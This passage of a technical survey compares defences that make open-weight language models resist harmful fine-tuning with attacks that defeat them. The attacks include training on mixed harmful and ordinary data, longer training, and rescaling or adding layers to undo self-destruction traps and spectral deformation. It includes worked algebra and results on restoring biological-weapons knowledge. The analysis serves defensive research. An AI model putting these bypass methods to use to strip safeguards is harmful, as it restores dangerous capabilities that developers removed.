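where R_i is its rating, R̄ the average rating for that request and σ_R the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers, of which three are refusals rated 0 and one is helpful and rated 1. The average is 0.25. The helpful answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each refusal about −0.58, so training moves the model towards helping. If all four are refusals, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that request.

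The developer therefore wants the model to respond to a harmful request in practically the same way every time. Entropy measures how varied its choices are:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next word, and p is that word's probability. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% chance of one and a 1% chance of the other give 0.06. Feng and colleagues use reinforcement learning themselves, rewarding the model for low entropy on harmful requests.

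A second component, the Token Noiser, makes the model self-destruct. On harmful requests, it adds a little random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely words. Ordinary users don't notice because these words almost never appear in normal use. An attacker who overcomes the model's refusals has to move probability onto other words, which amplifies the noise until the model can no longer do the harmful task.

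Token Buncher's simulated attacker can use any reward and train for any length of time, as long as it learns from differences among answers that the released model writes. In tests on three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms, Token Buncher reduced harmfulness by an average of 52.4%. CTRAP, which was designed against attackers who train by imitation, reduced it by 10.1%. Token Buncher is also specialized, so Feng and colleagues combine it with a defence against imitation, such as SEAM, for attackers who begin with imitation and then switch to rewards.

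### Two strategies and four templates

Put side by side, the simulated attackers look like this:

| Design | What the attacker optimizes | Horizon | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Accuracy on one harmful task | Up to 16 steps | Adam, with a trained learning rate |
| SEAM | Prediction of harmful answers | The next small step | Plain gradient descent |
| CTRAP | Prediction of harmful answers | One step | Plain gradient descent |
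| SDD | Harmful answers over the original ones | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Token Buncher | Ratings of its answers to harmful requests | Unspecified | Reinforcement learning |

All five predicted attackers start from the released parameters, or from the current version of them while the developer is still training. The length of the predicted attacks is their least realistic feature, yet MLAC and SEAM both withstood much longer attacks of the expected kind. The first two results that broke this pattern, CTRAP against training with rewards and SEAM against direct editing of the parameters, involved different kinds of attack from the ones predicted.

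Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, including every design in the table except Token Buncher, into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to keep harmful training from making progress. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, use self-destruction. MLAC counts as anchoring because it keeps the harmful loss high.

The same fifteen defences fit four templates for the loss. In each, L_align is the ordinary loss for a safe and useful model.

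| Template | Loss | Assumption about the attacker | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Disturbs the model only within the limits Δ | 6 |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Relies on the internal features that the developer scrambled | 2 |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | Trains much like the practice attack that leads to θ′ | 7 |
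| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Follows a path on which harm and loss of ability go together | 2 |

Two defences each combine two templates, so the last column adds up to 17. R_purge penalizes useful internal information about harmful inputs, and R penalizes whatever the developer does not want to find after the practice attack.

The strategies do not correspond one to one with the templates. MLAC and CTRAP are both look-ahead defences, but they use different choices of R. MLAC penalizes a low harmful error at θ′, while CTRAP penalizes a model that still works at θ′. SEAM and SDD use coupling. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that every template protects against an attacker with assumed limits, and that nothing enforces those limits after release.

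Newer work has tried to make the predicted attack more realistic. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, an anchoring defence that simulates many steps of full fine-tuning. It records the total change in the parameters and trains the model to stay safe when that change is added to it. Running a long practice attack before every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each recorded change for several updates.

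The paper also derives a limit on how wrong the developer's training signal can be. If the practice attack has T_train steps and the real one has T_test, which is at least as many, the relative error σ satisfies approximately

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of one gradient relative to the other. The second term disappears when the practice attack is as long as the real one, but the first remains and grows with the length of the real attack. The derivation also assumes that both attacks use the same data and learning rate, but the weight holder chooses these after release. PATCHER's attacker takes more steps but still optimizes only for harm.

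### Where the trap lies

A made-up model with two parameters, u and v, shows why that matters. It comes from none of these papers and is far simpler than any language model. Let

L_h = ½(u + 0.1v − 1)² and L_c = 4.5u²

The developer releases the model at u = 0, v = 0. Its capability loss there is 0 and its harmful loss is 0.5, so it is useful and safe.

An attacker who trains on the harmful loss alone moves u ten times as fast as v, because u has ten times as much effect on that loss. Training ends near (0.99, 0.10), where the harmful loss is 0 but the capability loss has risen to 4.4 and the model is useless. After the first step, the cosine similarity between the two gradients stays at −0.995, close to the −1 that SEAM aims for, so the trap is excellent by that measure.

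But the point (0, 10) has a harmful loss of 0 and a capability loss of 0, so the model there is fully harmful and fully capable. The attacker missed it because reaching it means changing v a lot and u very little.

Training on the sum of the two losses does lower the harmful loss, but slowly. The summed loss curves steeply in one direction (curvature about 10) and very gently in the other (about 0.009). The steep direction rules out learning rates above 0.2, so progress along the gentle direction is slow. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker needs about 2,060 steps to bring the harmful loss down to 0.01, whereas training on harm alone takes 19.

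The attacker can also rewrite the model before training. Put v = 100v′ and treat v′ as the parameter. The function is the same, and the released model still sits at (0, 0), but a small change in v′ now has ten times as much effect on the harmful loss as the same change in u. Training on harm alone then ends at about u = 0.01, v = 9.9, with a capability loss of 0.0004. The rewritten loss is steeper and needs a smaller learning rate. At 0.005, the harmful loss falls below 0.01 in three steps. (A defence called spectral deformation uses the same freedom the other way round, rewriting a model to make its training slow.)

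| Attack | Final u | Final v | Final capability loss | Steps to a harmful loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss only | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Sum of both losses | 0 | 10 | 0 | About 2,060 |
| Harmful loss only, after rewriting v | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.0004 | 3 |

The trap lies only on the path the developer expects the attacker to take, not at every point where the model would be harmful. A developer could cover more paths, for instance by adding a penalty on v, but only after thinking of them. The good point and the right rewriting are easy to find in this example because the whole loss fits on one line. In a language model with billions of parameters, an attacker may know that such points exist but not which direction they lie in or how much training it takes to reach them, so outside researchers have had to find out by attacking real models.

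## Attackers who pursue a different training objective or train for longer

The trap in a self-destructing model works best on an attacker who minimizes harmful loss and nothing else. Real attackers also want a model that still works, and they can add that to the training objective:

L_atk = L_h + μL_c

Here μ is the weight on capability loss. Mixing ordinary examples with the harmful ones has roughly the same effect, with μ depending on the proportions.

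Training on both losses follows directly from the attacker's goal, since an attack succeeds only if both end up low. SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all rely on the attacker training on harmful loss alone. Tests in which they defeat such an attacker are therefore weak evidence that they would defeat one who trains on both.

### What changes when capability counts

Suppose training could end in either a collapsed model, with a harmful loss of 1.0 and a capability loss of 6.0, or an intact one, with a harmful loss of 1.2 and a capability loss of 1.5. The collapsed model is slightly better on harmful loss alone. Adding the capability loss with weight μ = 1 gives totals of 7.0 for the collapsed model and 2.7 for the intact one, so the intact model is far better. Something similar happens at each training step, although the optimizer doesn't compare finished models. When the parameters move towards collapse,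 the capability loss rises, and its gradient pushes them back.

SEAM's opposed gradients slow this attack but don't necessarily stop it. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that their cosine similarity is −0.9. A small step on harmful loss alone lowers that loss by η and raises the capability loss by 0.9η, which is the damage SEAM is designed to cause. A step on the sum of the two losses lowers each of them by 0.1η, so the attacker makes a tenth of the progress without damaging the model's capability. Training on the sum makes no progress only when the similarity is exactly −1. In the two-parameter model, training on both losses likewise reached the good point, but took about 2,060 steps instead of 19.

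The trap therefore only delays this attacker. The length of the delay depends on how close to −1 the similarity stays as the parameters change, and the formula for SEAM's loss doesn't determine that.

The developer could try to predict this attacker instead, but legitimate users also train the model to do better at ordinary tasks, and most of the attacker's data may be identical to theirs. A defence that penalised any training that lowers the model's loss on those tasks would ruin it for legitimate users.

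Wang and colleagues tested how SEAM affects a user whose work comes close to the forbidden subjects. They fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with sensible answers. Afterwards it wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. Its average on the four general tests rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. A developer would want these results, but the protected model has to start resisting or collapsing at some point between this harmless data and purely harmful data, and an attacker can try any mixture of the two.

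### An experiment missing from the later version

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who counts capability in *One Step to the Side*, the May 2026 version of their paper. The October 2026 version, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, omits the experiment. Its abstract, discussion and conclusion do not mention it or give a reason for dropping it. The reason may have nothing to do with whether the results were right, but readers cannot tell, so the May results deserve less weight than the ones that replaced them.

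The experiment covered six defences. Four were anchoring defences:

- Vaccine disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training, so that the training holds up when fine-tuning disturbs them later.
- VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily.
- Booster penalizes the drop in harmful loss after one simulated harmful step.
- Unlearn-Smooth tries to make the removal of harmful knowledge hard to reverse.

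The other two, CTRAP and SDD, were self-destructing. SEAM was not among the six, although the text extended its conclusion to SEAM as well.

Zloczower and colleagues attacked five of the defences on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three times each. For Unlearn-Smooth, they used a single model that its designers had released. The attacker trained on 10,000 harmful examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, weighting the two losses equally. A classifier then judged the responses to 18,189 harmful prompts. The share of harmful responses rose by 20.0 to 73.8 percentage points, while average capability mostly stayed about the same.

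A second set of results in the same version of the paper weakens this apparently strong support for the argument about capability. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each defence's own published attack to check that they had reproduced the defence properly, and SDD failed that check. After an attack with only 100 harmful examples and no ordinary ones, the share of harmful responses rose by 57.0, 68.9 and 78.5 points on the three models. Average capability changed by less than 2 points, so there was no collapse for a capability term to prevent.

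This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that their SDD model lost more than a third of its MMLU score when they fine-tuned it on harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues trained their own SDD models and used a different attack, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. Either way, SDD's failure here is evidence about SDD, not about the attacker's objective.

CTRAP is the better example because its harmful share rose by only 2.0 to 7.5 points under the published attack but by 22.9 to 37.5 points under the new one. Vaccine shows a similar contrast on two of its three models, but on the third, Llama-3.1-8B, the published attack had already raised the harmful share by 63.6 points.

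Even for CTRAP, though, the two attacks differed in more than their objective. The published attack used about 50 harmful examples, a tenth of its 500 examples, while the new attack used 10,000 harmful examples. The rest of the published attack's data were ordinary examples, so the supposedly naive attacker was already training for capability. The same holds for the published attacks on Vaccine, VAA and Booster. A fair test would keep the harmful data fixed and change only the weight on capability. Without such a test, the larger amount of harmful data explains CTRAP's result about as well as the new objective does.

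### Longer training on harmful data alone

The October version concerns an attacker who trains for longer. The attack uses only harmful answers and has no capability term, so apart from its length it is close to the attack that CTRAP's designers predicted. It makes three passes through 9,000 examples, which takes 3,375 training steps.

Zloczower and colleagues tried this on the same six defences, now with four models and three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the unprotected models in the same way. They tested each model 21 times during the attack. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request, which is closer to what an attacker cares about than a yes-or-no judgement of whether it is harmful. They measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests.

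In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Zloczower and colleagues did not set thresholds for a successful attack, so the 72 include any run in which harmfulness rose, however slightly. Some of these attackers would have ended with a less harmful model than they wanted.

Four runs at the highest learning rate show how much the outcomes varied:

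| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defences made almost no difference at this learning rate. All six protected models, including those with CTRAP and SDD, ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528.

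The CTRAP run on Zephyr is the most informative result on self-destruction. The model lost about an eighth of its score but still scored 50%, while guessing would be right only about a quarter of the time on most of these questions. Most attackers would accept that loss. CTRAP simulates a single step of harmful training, but here the attacker took thousands of steps and ended up with a harmful model that mostly still worked.

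This result makes it harder to generalize from the earlier experiments. MLAC and SEAM had both withstood attacks much longer than the ones they simulated, which suggested that the length of the simulated attack might not matter much. For CTRAP, either that length or the amount of harmful data seems to matter. Yi and colleagues had attacked it with 500 harmful examples, and this attack used 18 times as many.

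The capability of Qwen3 with VAA collapsed to roughly the level of guessing, although nobody designed VAA to self-destruct. So a collapse during an attack is not enough to show that a trap caused it. The model may have been fragile, perhaps because of how the defence altered it.

On Zephyr, by contrast, VAA kept harmfulness low at every learning rate, the clearest exception in the experiment. But the protected model scored only 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr, and this loss would affect every ordinary user. Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the protection would survive an even longer attack.

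The usual measure of how much a defence slows an attacker is recovery time, the number of training steps needed to restore the suppressed behaviour. In most of the protected runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. The attacker therefore seems to have needed little extra training, which is a more damaging result than the paper's emphasis on continued training suggests. The measurements are too coarse to give exact recovery times, because the learning rate was still rising during the first few hundred steps and a shorter attack would have used a different schedule.

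The experiment was also limited to one random seed per run and one harmful dataset. The attacker repeated the same examples, so the results are better evidence about extra steps than about extra data. Zloczower and colleagues had also used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, which may make those defences look better at preserving capability than they are. None of the six defences works by removing information.

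They do not include SEAM either. The best evidence on how SEAM handles long training still comes from its designers, whose attacks of up to 25,000 steps failed. Those attacks were much longer than the ones that defeated CTRAP. The failure of two other self-destructing designs does not show that SEAM fails too, particularly as it uses a different method from either. But the designers' result will not be settled until someone else has tried to break SEAM with long training.

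### What SEAM's designers tested

Wang and colleagues considered attackers who would adapt to SEAM. One attacker added a term for ordinary tasks to the training objective, as in the formula above. Another added random noise to the gradients, which might move the parameters off the path where the trap lies. The researchers report that SEAM remained robust against both.

Their experiment with mixed data is also relevant to this attacker. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the highest share they tried, the model kept its capability, and its harmfulness score ended only half a point below the level at which they would count it as compromised. In the May experiment by Zloczower and colleagues, half of the attacker's examples were harmful.

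A larger share of harmful data might set off the collapse, as purely harmful data did at the higher learning rates. But some mixture between 20% and 100% might get past the threshold and leave the model intact. At 20%, SEAM kept the model far less harmful than an unprotected one, but it is still unknown whether it would do so against a mixture chosen to defeat it.

In discussing the limitations of their work, Wang and colleagues suggest that future research examine attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities. Such attacks are harder to defend against than those that only add a general term for ordinary tasks to the training objective. SEAM sets the gradient of ordinary training against the average gradient of 4,000 harmful examples from many categories. An attacker who wants help with a single kind of fraud follows the gradient for that fraud, which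 may oppose ordinary ability less than the average does. The attack on unfamiliar categories, in which gentle training produced a small breach without a collapse, is some evidence of the same weakness.

### Training against a stronger simulated attacker

If simulated attacks are too short, a developer can make them longer, as PATCHER, the anchoring defence from June 2026, does. In the main experiments, its simulated attacker trains for 300 steps, the developer then uses the recorded change for 1,000 steps of defensive training, and the cycle runs 15 times.

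*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports tests in which the real attacker trained for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. So unlike PATCHER's simulated attacker, the real one also wanted the model to be good at mathematics.

The table gives the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, that the attacked model fully carried out. Each row uses harmful examples from a different dataset. The comparison model had only ordinary safety training.

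| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, which the simulated attacker also used | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

When the attacker's data came from the same source as the developer's, PATCHER cut the success rate by two-thirds. The model could still learn the mathematics, so the low rate was not a side effect of a broken model. This is good evidence that a defence can withstand a kind of attacker it did not simulate. The advantage shrank with PKU-SafeRLHF. With Toxic-DPO it nearly disappeared on these requests, though it was larger on two other sets, where success rates fell from 25.2% to 15.7% and from 71.1% to 57.3%. The attacker chooses the data, so the developer cannot know which row of the table will apply.

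PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack lasted 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the number of steps rose to 300, then levelled off. The PATCHER paper suggests that past this point, the difference between the developer's data and the attacker's matters more than the difference in length between the simulated and real attacks. The paper's mathematical bound leaves out the difference in data.

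PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Its designers think that larger datasets make training follow more varied paths, some of which the simulated attacks never covered. They report that the protection still works across different numbers of steps, shares of harmful data and dataset sizes. But if they are right about the cause, an attacker gains by collecting more examples, and BeaverTails alone has thousands that anyone can download.

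The compute needed for training limits how far the developer can go in response. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, even though it reuses each simulated attack for 1,000 steps. Reusing each one for only 200 steps cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%, but it requires simulating five times as many attacks for the same amount of defensive training. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger tests used models with 4 and 8 billion. The largest open-weight models would need much more compute.

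PATCHER isn't a self-destructing model, so its results do not show that a trap would benefit equally from longer simulations. CTRAP would be the natural method to test this on, since it already simulates one step of the attacker's training. Yi and colleagues found that enlarging that step did not help, but they did not try simulating hundreds of ordinary-sized steps instead.

### Ordinary changes to the test

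In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that much smaller changes than the deliberate ones above could be enough to get past a defence. They re-examined two published defences: RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal features for harmful inputs, and TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks of many steps. How strong these looked depended on details an attacker could change by accident, such as the random order of the training examples, the fine-tuning software and the format of the prompts. Qi and colleagues concluded that developers should make narrower claims and state exactly which attacks they cover.

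TAR also did badly in the PATCHER experiments. After the BeaverTails attack, the model trained with TAR carried out 91.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training. The experiments used a different model and a different kind of harm from those TAR's designers had focused on, so the result may reflect the difficulty of moving a defence to a new setting more than a weakness in TAR itself. Still, it suggests that simulating many steps is not enough on its own.

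Neither RepNoise nor TAR is a self-destructing model, but the lesson about testing applies to self-destructing models too. SEAM's testing follows part of it. Wang and colleagues ran their main attack 20 times with different random seeds, and the results hardly varied. At the lowest learning rate, for example, the standard deviation of harmfulness was 0.7. PATCHER's designers used five seeds. Repeating a test with new seeds guards against a lucky run, but it doesn't show what would happen with another team's training software or another source of harmful data.

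Methods that involve no gradient training can weaken these safeguards too, as Wang and colleagues found with SEAM.

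## Attackers who rewrite the same model in different parameters

The attackers described so far chose their own objective, data and length of training, but they all started from the parameters the developer published. An attacker can also reparameterize the model before training, which means replacing those parameters with others that compute the same function. The two versions behave identically but can respond very differently to training, and self-destruction depends on that response.

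### Two layers and a scale factor

The scaling described earlier for a single unit also works for a whole layer at once. Take a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂:

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x)

An attacker can multiply every weight in W₁ by any positive number α and divide every weight in W₂ by α without changing the output for any input.

Language models allow something similar in attention, the part of the network that weighs how relevant each word is to the others. To score a pair of words, attention turns one into a list of numbers called a query and the other into a list called a key, then takes the dot product of the two lists. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves every score unchanged. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled whole language models this way in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*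 (2026). The rescaling takes a single pass over the query and key weights and needs no training or data.

### Rewriting as a change of training rule

Their paper, from October 2026, also gives an exact account of what such a rewriting does to gradient descent. Suppose the attacker replaces the parameters θ with θ′ = Aθ, where A is an invertible matrix that leaves the function unchanged. The loss is then unchanged too:

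L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ

Differentiating both sides gives Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The gradient at the new parameters is therefore A⁻ᵀ∇L(θ), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ, and one step of gradient descent on them is

θ′ ← θ′ − ηA⁻ᵀ∇L(θ)

Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this step back into the original parameters:

θ ← θ − ηP∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

P is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient before a training step. Training the rewritten model with plain gradient descent has the same effect, at every step, as training the original model with P applied to the gradient.

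The formula holds for the single-unit network from earlier, with output v × max(0, w × x). Changing w = 2 and v = 3 to w = 20 and v = 0.3 multiplies w by 10 and v by 0.1, so P multiplies the gradient for w by 0.01 and the gradient for v by 100. At x = 1, the gradient of the output is 3 for w and 2 for v, and P changes these to 0.03 and 200. With a learning rate of 0.01, the original parameters move to w = 1.9997 and v = 1, and the output falls from 6 to 2.00, as it did in the rewritten network.

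### Turning opposed gradients around

SEAM's loss pushes the harmful gradient g_h and the capability gradient g_c in opposite directions, so that a step towards harm damages the model. The preconditioner changes that calculation. (What follows is simple algebra that appears in none of the papers cited here.) After a small step on harmful loss, the two losses change by approximately

harmful loss: −η g_hᵀPg_h
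capability loss: −η g_cᵀPg_h

Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss is g_h = (1, 1) and the gradient of the capability loss is g_c = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −1, so ordinary training on the harmful loss raises the capability loss. Now suppose the attacker can double the first parameter and halve the second without changing the model's function. Training in the new parameters multiplies the first component of the gradient by ¼ and the second by 4, so P = diag(¼, 4). Then g_cᵀPg_h = −0.5 + 4 = 3.5, which is positive, so the same training now lowers the capability loss.

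| Starting point | Change in harmful loss | Change in capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Released parameters | −2η | +η |
| Rewritten parameters | −4.25η | −3.5η |

The same harmful objective now makes the model better at ordinary tasks because the rewriting changes how far the two parameters move relative to each other. A larger learning rate could not have done this, since it increases the damage along with the progress.

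Unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some direction lowers both losses, and a suitable P turns the harmful gradient into that direction. If they are exactly opposed, g_c = −kg_h for some positive k. Then g_cᵀPg_h = −kg_hᵀPg_h, which is negative for every P, so no preconditioner of this kind exists.

Stronger opposition makes the attacker's task harder. If c is the cosine similarity, the largest factor in P must be more than (1 − c)/(1 + c) times the smallest. That ratio is 19 for a similarity of −0.9 and 199 for −0.99. The ratio between the largest and smallest scale factors applied to the parameters is the square root of this, or about 4 and 14. These numbers are modest, but the calculation assumes that the attacker can choose any P.

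A real model's symmetries supply only some of them. Rescaling multiplies whole blocks of parameters, such as all the query weights in an attention head, by one number each. The quantity that matters is then a weighted sum over blocks:

g_cᵀPg_h = Σ pᵢ (g_c,ᵢ · g_h,ᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the positive factor for block i, and the bracket is the dot product of the two gradients within that block. In the example, the two blocks contributed −2 and +1, so the attacker could make the sum positive by shrinking the first contribution and enlarging the second. If each block had contributed −0.5, no rescaling could have made the sum positive. SEAM's loss measures the similarity of the gradients over all the parameters together, so the gradients can still agree within individual blocks. A developer could penalize agreement in each block separately, although some symmetries also mix the parameters within a block.

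Wang and colleagues found that SEAM's trap held against AdamW in most of their attacks. This is some evidence in SEAM's favour, because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, which is a form of preconditioning that SEAM's formula does not allow for. But Adam sets its scaling from the size of past gradients, while an attacker who rewrites the model can look for a scaling that preserves the model's abilities.

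The algebra also covers only one small step, and a rewriting that makes the first step harmless may not make the five-hundredth harmless.

### Spectral deformation

A developer can rewrite a model before releasing it, choosing parameters from which training goes badly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call their version spectral deformation, or SpecDef (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, February 2026).

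For example, a weight of 1 can be replaced with the product of two weights, a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001. The model's output stays the same, but a change of 0.0001 in b changes the product by 1. For the loss ½(ab − y)², where y is the target, the curvature in b is a², or 100 million. Gradient descent on b is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.00000002, which is 2 divided by the curvature. At a higher rate, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges, but a rate low enough to be stable barely moves most of the model's other weights.

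SpecDef does this to whole matrices. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values. The developer selects a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a factor α, and inserts after each one an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In the main language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues changed the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. Changing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds.

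They then proved that large singular values force large curvature somewhere in the loss, provided that the matrices on either side line up well enough with the enlarged directions. The link from curvature to training time is standard theory. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the best method that uses only gradients reaches an error ε within about

√(2LD²/ε)

steps, where L is the largest curvature and D the distance to the solution. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies this number by 100. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, and a developer needs to know that no smaller number would do. The case for SpecDef therefore rests largely on experiments.

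### Divergence as a defence

In those experiments, a run counted as divergent when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, a rise of about 0.69 in its prediction error. Rosati and colleagues follow Henderson and colleagues in counting such a collapse as a success for the defence.

The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which an earlier method had removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The attacker tried to restore this knowledge by training the model on questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of it. The attack counted as successful if the model reached 60% accuracy. Without SpecDef, this took between 20 and 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates had diverged by the first check, after ten steps. All ten earlier defences tested failed at one or more of these rates. SpecDef barely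 affected ordinary use, and even at α = 1 billion, scores on four general tests changed by no more than a point.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, however. In another test, the attacker trained the Llama model to answer harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, an unprotected model took about 293 steps to give harmful answers to more than 60% of them. With α = 10,000, the three runs stopped after an average of 13 steps. A run stopped early only when it diverged or passed 60%, and at least one had not diverged, so the attack must have succeeded in that run, in no more than 20 steps. The next value tried, α = 1 million, was the first at which every run diverged. Rosati and colleagues say that small multipliers are not meant to give protection, because larger gradients speed training up until they make it unstable.

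SpecDef also blocks fine-tuning for any purpose. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would run into the same instability as an attacker. SEAM, CTRAP and SDD are designed to allow harmless fine-tuning, so SpecDef is a poor substitute for them. It is still useful evidence of how much parameterization alone can do.

### The cost of undoing it

The same paper then explains why SpecDef cannot stop a determined attacker. Two theorems make the argument.

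Theorem 7 shows that a developer can raise a network's curvature without limit only through its weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through the layers in order, with inputs of bounded size. It also assumes that the functions between layers do not amplify signals much and have similarly limited first and second derivatives. The curvature is built from products of inputs, derivatives and weights, and these assumptions put fixed limits on the inputs and derivatives. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common modern architectures under further technical conditions.

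Theorem 8 gives the attacker's cost. Let n be the number of weight matrices and M the largest singular value in any of them. By adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the function. The attack spreads one enormous stretch over several matrices. If M is 1 million, one extra layer for each original layer brings it down to 1,000, two bring it down to 100, and five bring it down to 10. A developer who raises M to 1 billion adds only three more layers per original layer to the cost of getting back to 10. The added cost is linear in k but only logarithmic in M.

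Rosati and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with a single deformed layer. One added layer restored training at α = 100,000, two at 1 million and three at 1 billion. Undoing the deformation took more added parameters when it covered every layer. SpecDef itself enlarged a model from 360 million parameters to 876 million. The attacker then had to enlarge the protected model about fourfold at α = 100,000, sixfold at 1 million and tenfold at 10 million.

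A tenfold increase would deter someone attacking a large model with one graphics card, but probably not a government. The actual increase may also be smaller, because Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could undo their construction by combining each deformed matrix with the layer that compensates for it. They rely on the theorem for versions that hide the deformation better.

Theorem 7 covers only defences that raise the largest curvature without limit, although Rosati and colleagues write that the attack applies to any open-weight method that maximizes training time for unsafe objectives. Their measurements showed that earlier defences such as RepNoise and TAR leave the singular values close to those of an ordinary model, and in an appendix they accept that their framework does not rule out such defences as a class. It also does not rule out SEAM, which is designed to make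 harmful training destructive but need not make it unstable.

### Rescaling as an attack on earlier defences

In the appendix, Rosati and colleagues also tested the method against other defences by applying a mild deformation (α = 10) to 20 layers of each of seven models with existing protections. Before the deformation, none of the models reached 60% on WMDP-bio within 510 training steps. Afterwards, six did, in an average of 23 to 196 steps depending on the model. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51%, and at least one of its runs diverged.

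These differences are large, but a higher learning rate may be able to do most of what the rewriting did. The rewriting also sped up the unprotected model, from 100 steps to 20. In the paper's main comparison, all seven protected models reached 60% within an average of 30 to 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 without any rewriting, so the protections were already weak against a well-tuned attack.

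In an experiment in the October paper, Rosati and colleagues trained one matrix on top of a fixed language model and multiplied the signals entering it by a factor s. Plain gradient descent then behaves exactly as if the learning rate had been multiplied by s². The median recovery took one step with s = 1 and 306 steps with s = 0.02. Dividing the learning rate by s² restores the original path. A scale factor that affects everything the attacker trains equally is therefore no obstacle to an attacker who tries several learning rates. To change the path in a way that a single learning rate can't undo, a rewriting has to scale some trained parameters differently from others.

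### A ceiling on guarantees

A developer would like to measure something about a model before release and promise that an attack will take at least a certain number of steps. The October paper sets a limit on such promises. Let γ be the measured quantity, B(γ) the promised minimum and τ(θ) the recovery time from parameters θ. If γ is the same for every rewriting of the model, then

B(γ) ≤ the smallest τ(θ′) among all the rewritings θ′

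The proof is that every version has the same γ and so gets the same promise, which must hold even for the version that recovers fastest. If one version takes 280 steps to recover and another takes 25, the developer can promise no more than 25 for either. The promise may still be useful if every version recovers slowly.

Rosati and colleagues apply this to mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Some defences aim to remove all information about a harmful task from the model's internal signals, but that alone guarantees only that relearning the task takes at least one training step. They give the example of a model that outputs aX, where X is +1 or −1 and the correct answer is X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate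 of 1 takes a to 1, where every answer is correct.

The same ceiling applies to measurements of what a model says, including refusal rates and test scores, since rewriting leaves them all alone.

Rewriting the model does change SEAM's cosine similarity. In the two-parameter example, the similarity goes from −0.32 in the released model to +0.76 after the rewriting, although the function is identical. A strongly negative value therefore describes one version of the model and is little evidence about the others an attacker could reach.

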